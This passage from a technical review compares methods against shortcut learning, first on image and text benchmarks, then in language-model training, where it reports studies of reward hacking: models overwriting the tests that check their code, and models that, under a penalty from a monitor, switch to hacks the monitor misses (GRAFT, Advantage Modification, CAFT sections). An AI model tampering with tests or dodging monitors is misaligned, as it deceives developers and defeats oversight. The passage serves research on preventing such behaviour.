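| Gradient reversal | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

On CelebA, which has a single shortcut, spectral decoupling matched Group DRO without using shortcut labels in training. When the data contained several shortcuts, the methods in both families that needed labels did worse than ERM. Models trained with group weighting or Group DRO relied less on the labelled property but still relied heavily on the other shortcuts.

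Labelling every property did not help. Ten digits and seven properties with ten values each define 100 million possible groups, far more than there are images, so most groups are empty and many of the rest contain a single image. The same problem occurred on GQA-OOD, where Group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups and 19.4% with 133,328.

Learning from Failure did much better on Biased MNIST because it weights images by difficulty without defining groups. But it scored below ERM on CelebA, where Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. They ran each method only once on CelebA and GQA-OOD, so small differences on those datasets mean little.

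They also varied the criterion for choosing settings. If p_g is group g's share of the training data, the criterion is

Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^α

At α = 1 the criterion is average accuracy on the training mix, and at α = 0 it counts every group equally. On the two hundred examples, the model that follows the shortcut scores 95% at α = 1 and 50% at α = 0, while the model that follows the core feature scores 80% at both. The criterion selects the core-feature model only when α is below about 0.47. On CelebA, group weighting and Group DRO were among the methods whose accuracy on blond men varied most as α changed. Accuracy with gradient reversal varied little but was no better than with ERM.

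### Recent scores on the standard datasets

The table below gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets, from papers published in 2025 and 2026. The figures for ERM, Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) and SCER come from Park and colleagues, who took all but their own results from an earlier benchmark. The Just Train Twice figures are the original ones, as repeated in *Let Samples Speak* (2025). The last row shows results for the classification tree of Garg and colleagues.

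| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Tuning | 69.1 (84.1) | 62.6 (95.1) | 63.7 (85.4) |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 78.6 (88.8) | 89.0 (91.4) | 70.6 (81.8) |
| DFR | Refitting and tuning | 91.0 (92.3) | 90.4 (91.9) | 69.6 (83.3) |
| SCER | Training and tuning | 91.2 (92.1) | 91.4 (92.7) | 74.0 (81.7) |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 69.3 (91.1) |
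| Classification tree | None | 88.0 (92.8) | 86.1 (88.4) | Not tested |

SCER has the highest worst-group accuracy in every column, but GERNE, a reweighting method that uses the same labels, scores within about a point of it on all three datasets. Reweighting also remains competitive with less supervision. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA among compared methods that use group labels only for tuning.

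Scores for the same method differ more between papers than the leading methods differ from each other. Group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds in this table, but it scored 91.4% in the original paper and 87.1% when Idrissi and colleagues reran it. Just Train Twice scores 86.7% here and 72.0% in Park and colleagues' full results. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues used Group DRO with early stopping, which scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and reduced SCER's lead from 12.6 points to one.

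The gap between methods is much wider when the training set contains no conflicting examples. Without them, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6% in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). By contrast, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% for a method that makes a pretrained vision-language model's representations insensitive to the background. The two results come from different starting models, so the choice of method alone does not explain the difference. The second result does show that a network can do well on this version of Waterbirds, where SITAR scored 31.0%.

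### Average accuracy, variation, computing time and tuning

On CelebA, SCER's worst-group accuracy was 28.8 points higher than ERM's, but its average accuracy was 2.4 points lower. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 10.3 points higher and its average accuracy 3.7 points lower. Methods with less supervision tend to lose more average accuracy. In Garg and colleagues' own comparison on CelebA, the classification tree's average accuracy was 7.3 points below the ERM network's, while Group DRO's was 2.9 points below.

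On Waterbirds, the same remedy can appear to raise or lower average accuracy, depending on how researchers calculate the average. Park and colleagues list ERM's average as 84.1%, which every remedy in the table exceeds. Garg and colleagues list it as 97.3%, which none of the remedies reaches. The two figures most likely differ because the lower one weights the groups by their shares of the test set, where backgrounds are balanced, and the higher one by their shares of the training set.

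**Variation between runs.** *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) excluded 33 of its 200 runs on Waterbirds and CelebA from the main analysis because their worst-group accuracy fell below a minimum set for each training method. Failure in about one run in six matters to anyone who plans to train a single network. In Park and colleagues' full results, Just Train Twice had a standard deviation of 10.2 points on CelebA. On ColorMNIST at 99% correlation, the standard deviation was 10.0 points for balanced sampling and 2.2 for SCER. The ColorMNIST and retinal scan results together suggest that adding a penalty to balanced data can make the outcome more predictable even when it barely changes the mean.

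Rebalancing takes little computing time. On the X-rays, Müller and Berens needed 2 minutes to train with rebalancing, 3 with rebalancing and the distance-correlation penalty, 6 with ERM, 19 with gradient reversal and 52 with the mutual-information penalty. On the digits, the mutual-information penalty took more than eight hours, compared with one minute for rebalancing. Each SCER training step took 8% longer than a Group DRO step and 51% longer than an ERM step. SART took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

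Some reweighting methods are also slow. In Garg and colleagues' timings on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice took 567 minutes because it repeated each misclassified example 50 times. DFR took 20 minutes, nearly all of it for the initial ERM training, and the classification tree took 28 minutes.

Tuning can take far more compute than the method itself. The search for SART covered 80 combinations of settings, and Garg and colleagues ran 50 to 100 trials per dataset. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes resampling and reweighting as having no settings to tune. That is true of the weights, which the group sizes determine, but the results still depend on the learning rate and weight decay, as Shrestha and colleagues found on CelebA. SCER needs both of these settings, plus a step size for the group weights and two penalty strengths.

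To tune their tree without group labels, Garg and colleagues sorted validation images by the branch the network assigned them to and used accuracy in the worst branch as a substitute for worst-group accuracy. Over the course of training, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA. It was only 0.43 on handwritten digits where the small group consisted of eights. An ordinary network already classified most of those eights correctly, so its errors did little to identify which images belonged to the group.

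## Shortcuts in language-model training

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

Both kinds of training can teach shortcuts. The shortcut may be a spurious cue in the prompt, such as a profession that always predicts the right pronoun, or an unwanted generalisation, in which training on a narrow task changes how the model behaves elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it is often reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task, for instance by altering the test that checks the answer. Reward then takes the place of the label, and the hack predicts reward in training without achieving what the developers wanted.

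### Filtering gives an example zero weight

A common remedy is to delete training examples that show the unwanted behaviour. Deletion is the extreme case of sample reweighting, because it gives an example a weight of zero. The main theoretical objection to reweighting applies only to positive weights, so it does not apply to deletion.

Reinforcement learning already weights its examples. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward r_i gets the advantage

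A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Leaving out some refinements, the update is

θ ← θ + η · Σ_i A_i · ∂ ln π(y_i)/∂θ

where π(y_i) is the probability the model gives to answer y_i. The advantage is therefore a sample weight that can be negative.

Suppose a group contains a correct answer and a hack, which each earn a reward of 1, and two failures, which earn 0. The advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the hack as much as the correct answer. Filtering sets the hack's advantage to 0, which only stops training from reinforcing it. A penalty that cancels the hack's reward gives it an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the hack less likely, and raises the correct answer's advantage to 1.73.

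Filtering can work very well when the labels are complete. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle in which they must combine numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the program that tests it, so it can earn the reward by changing either one. The researchers could also check with little compute whether the arithmetic was right, and they kept that check out of the reward.

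They fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini had written. All of these passed the returned test, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, were hacks. Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With it, Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking in more than 96% of its answers. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before fine-tuning, the same model's hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried. (Not every model was so easily led. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, even after fine-tuning on the unfiltered solutions.)

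Filtering is less reliable during reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares it with penalties for Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could overwrite the test. With no remedy, the model hacked about 79% of the time. With perfect labels, penalties kept hacking at about 0%, while under filtering the rate was 0.9% and rose slowly during training. The filter removed answers that passed only because they tampered with the test, but it kept correct answers that also tampered, and these became more common. Rewarding them reinforced the tampering along with the solution.

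When the researchers used less accurate monitors, filtering did worse. Across all accuracy levels, four filtered runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one penalised run. However, filtering lowered coding accuracy by about two points less than penalties did at the same monitor accuracy.

Azarbal reports in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still increase reward hacking. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. A filter that checks only the final answer does not remove such reasoning.

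### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

Filtering cannot help when every example contains the shortcut. For this case, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed a form of gradient modulation known as CAFT in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. The same team describes the steps in a post (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025).

1. Researchers look for directions in the model's activations that may represent unwanted concepts. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, compare its activations before and after, and use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the change. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.
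2. A person reads the texts that score highest or lowest on each direction and selects the directions that represent something the model should not use.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model while projecting the selected directions out of its activations.
4. They remove the projection, and the finished model runs as usual.

The projection also blocks the gradient. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let the columns of V be the unwanted directions, perpendicular to each other and of length 1. The next layer receives

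h' = P·h, where P = I − VVᵀ

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h'. The loss depends on h only through h', so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = Pᵀ·g = P·g

because P is symmetric. For any unwanted direction v, P·v is zero, so

v · (P·g) = (P·v) · g = 0

The gradient that reaches the earlier layers therefore has no component along v, regardless of an example's weight. The next layer cannot learn to use v either. If it computes W·h', the gradient for W is the product of a column vector and h'ᵀ, and h' has no component along v. The activations may still drift along v as a side effect of other changes, but no part of the gradient pushes them in that direction.

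On the two hundred examples, projecting out the shortcut gives the same result as masking it. Like masking, projection would not change any shortcut coefficient the model had already learned, so the coefficient would take effect again once the projection was removed. CAFT is therefore better suited to preventing a model from adopting a concept during fine-tuning than to undoing an existing reliance on it.

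kh4dien and colleagues used two kinds of multiple-choice task in which a cue agreed with the right answer throughout the training data. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training also matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions with two sets of answers, and the model had to learn which question to ignore. In the test data, the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and most versions of the two-question task. In some cases CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%, even though no training example contradicted the cue.

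Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Some of the directions that Casademunt and colleagues selected responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. The researchers report that CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold without degrading performance on the training task of writing insecure code. The reduction was 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B when the directions came from principal component analysis.

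Training on fewer examples served as a control for CAFT, because slower learning alone might reduce misalignment. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than the controls at the same level of skill in writing insecure code. Directions that people selected by reading also worked better than random or top-ranked directions.

CAFT failed on a two-question task that paired subject-verb agreement with pronouns, because the researchers had difficulty finding separate directions for such similar grammatical concepts. Directions from principal components worked better against misalignment, while those from sparse autoencoders worked better on the spurious cues, so a developer would not know in advance which type to use.

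If the estimated direction for a concept is 10 degrees off, the projection leaves about 17% of the concept's signal, and at 37 degrees it leaves 60%. Later layers can amplify what remains. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that removing one unwanted concept may lead the model to generalise in another unwanted way that nobody thought to block.

### Advantage Modification

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses a direction in the activations to identify likely hacks during reinforcement learning and reduces their reward, without editing the gradient inside the network. Like SART, this method, called Advantage Modification, uses internal information to set sample weights.

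To find the direction, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations other than coding. In one sentence of each pair the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, for example closing a support ticket without fixing the problem, and in the other the speaker does the job properly. The direction d is the average difference in activations over 60 of the pairs, and it separated all of the other 20 correctly. During training, the method gives each answer a score s_i by projecting its hidden states onto d, and compares the scores within each group:

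z_i = (s_i − mean score) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

If z_i is positive, the more successful of two versions changes the reward to

r_i' = r_i · (1 − α · σ(z_i))

where σ is the logistic function. Answers with below-average scores keep their full reward. GRPO then computes advantages from the new rewards.

The value of α affects whether an above-average answer keeps some of its reward or is penalized. For positive z, σ(z) lies between ½ and 1, so with α = 1 the answer keeps up to half its reward. Passing all the tests with code that compiles earns 3.5 in these experiments, so a hack with z = 1 would still earn 0.94, more than the 0.5 for code that compiles but fails. With α = 2, the value Wu and Tang chose, the multiplier is negative for all positive z, and the same hack earns −1.62. This sign change probably explains why hacking by Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α =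 2 and then levelled off.

The table gives results in percent. Wu and Tang measured how often the model hacked on programming problems where it could rewrite the test, and how often it solved problems where it could not. The judge penalty lowers the reward for answers that another language model classifies as hacks.

| Model | Hacked, no remedy | Hacked, judge penalty | Hacked, Advantage Modification | Solved, no remedy | Solved, judge penalty | Solved, Advantage Modification |
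|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | Not tested | 18.1 | 11.5 | Not tested | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | Not tested | 16.0 | 14.0 | Not tested | 24.5 |

Advantage Modification did somewhat better than the judge without needing labelled hacks, but it still left 15% to 25% of answers hacked. The Phi-4-mini and Llama models also solved fewer problems than they did after training without access to the test, when they solved 15.2% and 6.8% respectively.

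The formula also removes the reward from correct solutions with above-average scores. In a group without any hacks, this could affect about half the correct solutions. But the effect on performance was small. When hacking was impossible during training, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the problems with Advantage Modification and 15.2% without it.

Wu and Tang also projected the positive part of the direction out of the activations while the model wrote its answers. This left hacking at 72.3% for Phi-4-mini and 53.4% for Llama. This intervention is weaker than CAFT because it acts only while the model writes and does not constrain the update that follows.

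The main uncertainty is whether the direction will still identify hacks once training penalises answers that score high on it. In ordinary runs, it separated hacks from other answers almost perfectly, and it barely changed between the original model and models trained with or without access to the test. But those runs gave no extra reward to hacks that scored low on the direction, whereas under Advantage Modification such hacks would avoid the penalty and keep their full reward.

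Wu and Tang's experiments also suggest why hacking takes over. Early in training, the models tried to rewrite the tests but mostly failed, because their own solutions could not pass the rewritten versions. They then tried to solve the problems, with little success, and after about 25 steps went back to hacking, this time successfully. When easier problems made honest reward more common, Phi-4-mini never went back. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made both models return to hacking sooner. This resembles the competition between a shortcut and a core feature, with honest solving as the feature that is harder to learn.

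### Regularising the gradient without identifying hacks

Some methods change the gradient without any information about which answers are hacks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often lie at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the answer would lower it steeply. They penalise the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. If L is the negative of the expected reward, their update is equivalent to

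θ ← θ − η · [(1 − k) · ∇L(θ) + k · ∇L(θ + ε·∇L(θ))]

where ε is a small step and k depends on the strength of the penalty. At k = 1, this is sharpness-aware minimisation without its rescaling of the uphill step.

In one experiment, a small language model graded answers to mathematics problems, and the model being trained learned to get high grades for wrong answers. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters ended at 1.9% true accuracy without regularisation, 55.5% with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation shares a weakness with spectral decoupling, in that neither distinguishes the shortcut from other features. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a wrong answer if it lies on a broad, flat peak of the reward.

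### GRAFT

Developers often have a monitor that detects some hacks but misses others. If they penalise the hacks it catches, the others still receive as much reward as before, so training can shift towards them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* finds that monitors which convey more information through the reward suppress hacking better, but models also evade them more often.

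Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, keep the reward unchanged. Their method, GRAFT, uses the monitor only to determine which parameters an answer can change. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.

1. With both adapters switched on, the model writes answers, and the monitor flags the hacks it recognises.
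2. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with their gradient doubled.
3. In parallel, with only the retain adapter switched on, the model trains in a second environment that offers no way to hack. This is called the anchor environment.
4. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

This is a form of gradient routing. The multipliers are 0 on the retain adapter and 2 on the forget adapter for a flagged answer, and 1 on both adapters for an unflagged answer.

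The doubling keeps the total strength of the update from a flagged answer the same. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as a weak penalty. The optimiser Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which would undo this scaling, so Ward and colleagues compute that size from the gradients before routing.

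They also leave flagged answers out of the group average when computing advantages. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks, a correct answer and a failure. With all four included, the average reward is 0.75, so the correct answer's advantage would be 0.25 and the failure's −0.75, before dividing by the standard deviation. The retain adapter learns only from these two answers, so it would mostly receive negative updates. Averaging over only the unflagged answers changes the advantages to 0.5 and −0.5.

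Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in the *Countdown-Code* environment, after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the contaminated solutions. The model then hacked in 4.7% of its answers. Their monitor caught every instance of one kind of hack and none of the other kinds.

Without any remedy, the model came to hack in most of its answers. With a reward penalty, it stopped using the hack the monitor could detect but learned another, which it used in about 26% of answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that this model did not hack. With GRAFT, the model hacked in 1.6% of answers, less often than before reinforcement learning began. When Ward and colleagues kept GRAFT's two adapters and anchor environment but removed the routing, the model hacked in about 22% of answers even after they deleted one adapter.

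They measured honest performance on a version of the puzzle that could not be hacked. They report that GRAFT's solve rate was about 16 points above the starting model's, but the figures in their appendix, 79.2% and 60.2%, give a difference of 19 points. Either way, GRAFT matched the best of the other methods. The version without routing solved about as many puzzles, so routing removed the hacks without reducing the gain.

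Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why routing flagged hacks might also prevent unflagged ones. A model that already earns full reward from the flagged hack gains little by discovering another. If the forget adapter makes all kinds of hacking more likely, unflagged hacks will produce smaller gradients because the model already gives them a higher probability, much as learning a shortcut shrinks the gradients for other features. Finally, the forget adapter may absorb what the model learns from unflagged hacks, an effect Cloud and colleagues described.

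The evidence best supports the first explanation for Qwen3-8B, because the other kinds of hack never became common during training. That explanation cannot account for the results in some smaller tasks, where unflagged hacks continued throughout. Evidence for the other two explanations is weak.

### Routing compared with perfect filtering

Ward and colleagues also tested routing in the fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B, where they could compare it with perfect filtering. The training data were records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and perfect filtering removed every hack. GRAFT received labels for a random fifth of the hacks, so about 44% of its other training examples still contained hacks.

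The researchers evaluated each model on 99 new tasks. When the prompt explicitly told the model to find a way round the intended solution, the results were:

| Training | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Perfect filtering | About 30% |
| Same adapters, no routing | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT solved as many tasks without hacking as perfect filtering did. Filtering prevented the model from learning new hacks, but the model remained as likely to hack on request as it was before training. Giving a sample zero weight does not train the model out of a behaviour it already has. The reason routing did better is less clear, since the retain adapter never trained on the labelled hacks either.

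This comparison has several limitations. Each method had only one training run, and with 99 tasks, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring a direct instruction to hack is not necessarily desirable. Without that instruction, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. The missing labels were random, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds of hack.

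Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model tested the harder case, in which the monitor cannot recognise every kind of hack. In one, the model answered simple questions about objects, such as the colour of a banana, and earned extra reward for adding any of four emphatic words, only three of which the monitor recognised. Across the six tasks, models trained with penalties or filtering hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor missed, while GRAFT had the lowest hacking rate of the methods tested. GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise.

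The results could still depend on which hacks the monitor recognised. In an addition task, GRAFT had a hacking rate of about 60% when the recognised and unrecognised words were swapped. Routing works only if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks generalises to unflagged ones.

GRAFT's advantage also depends on how often hacking is possible. When Ward and colleagues changed the arithmetic environment so that only half the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did equally well. This simpler method adds a request to hack during training and removes it afterwards. It needs no extra parameters and uses the monitor only to help choose the prompt.

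The two adapters add about 57 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, or 0.7%, and half of them remain after the forget adapter is deleted. Deleting it can remove some of what the model learned about the intended task, because unflagged answers update both adapters. GRAFT often performed worse on that task than a reward penalty did.

The anchor environment for Qwen3-8B consisted of programming problems without an opportunity to hack. Such an environment may be hard to find for other tasks. Leaving it out made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B, as GRAFT still solved 77.8% of the puzzles and hacked in 0.4% of answers. In the toy tasks, however, leaving out the anchor training reduced performance on the intended task to near zero in two cases and below the original model's in a third.

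The anchor can be the same environment with a penalty on flagged hacks, which is how Ward and colleagues trained the retain adapter for the toy tasks. This combines sample reweighting with gradient modulation, since the penalty changes sample weights and the routing changes which parameters learn. It gives the model some incentive to evade the monitor, but much less than a penalty on every answer.

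Routing also does not make the model produce honest answers during training. In a harder version of a number-sorting task, the model came to hack on every prompt, even those where hacking earned no reward, so the retain adapter had no correctly sorted lists to learn from. A reward penalty did slightly better on this task because it changed which answers the model wrote.
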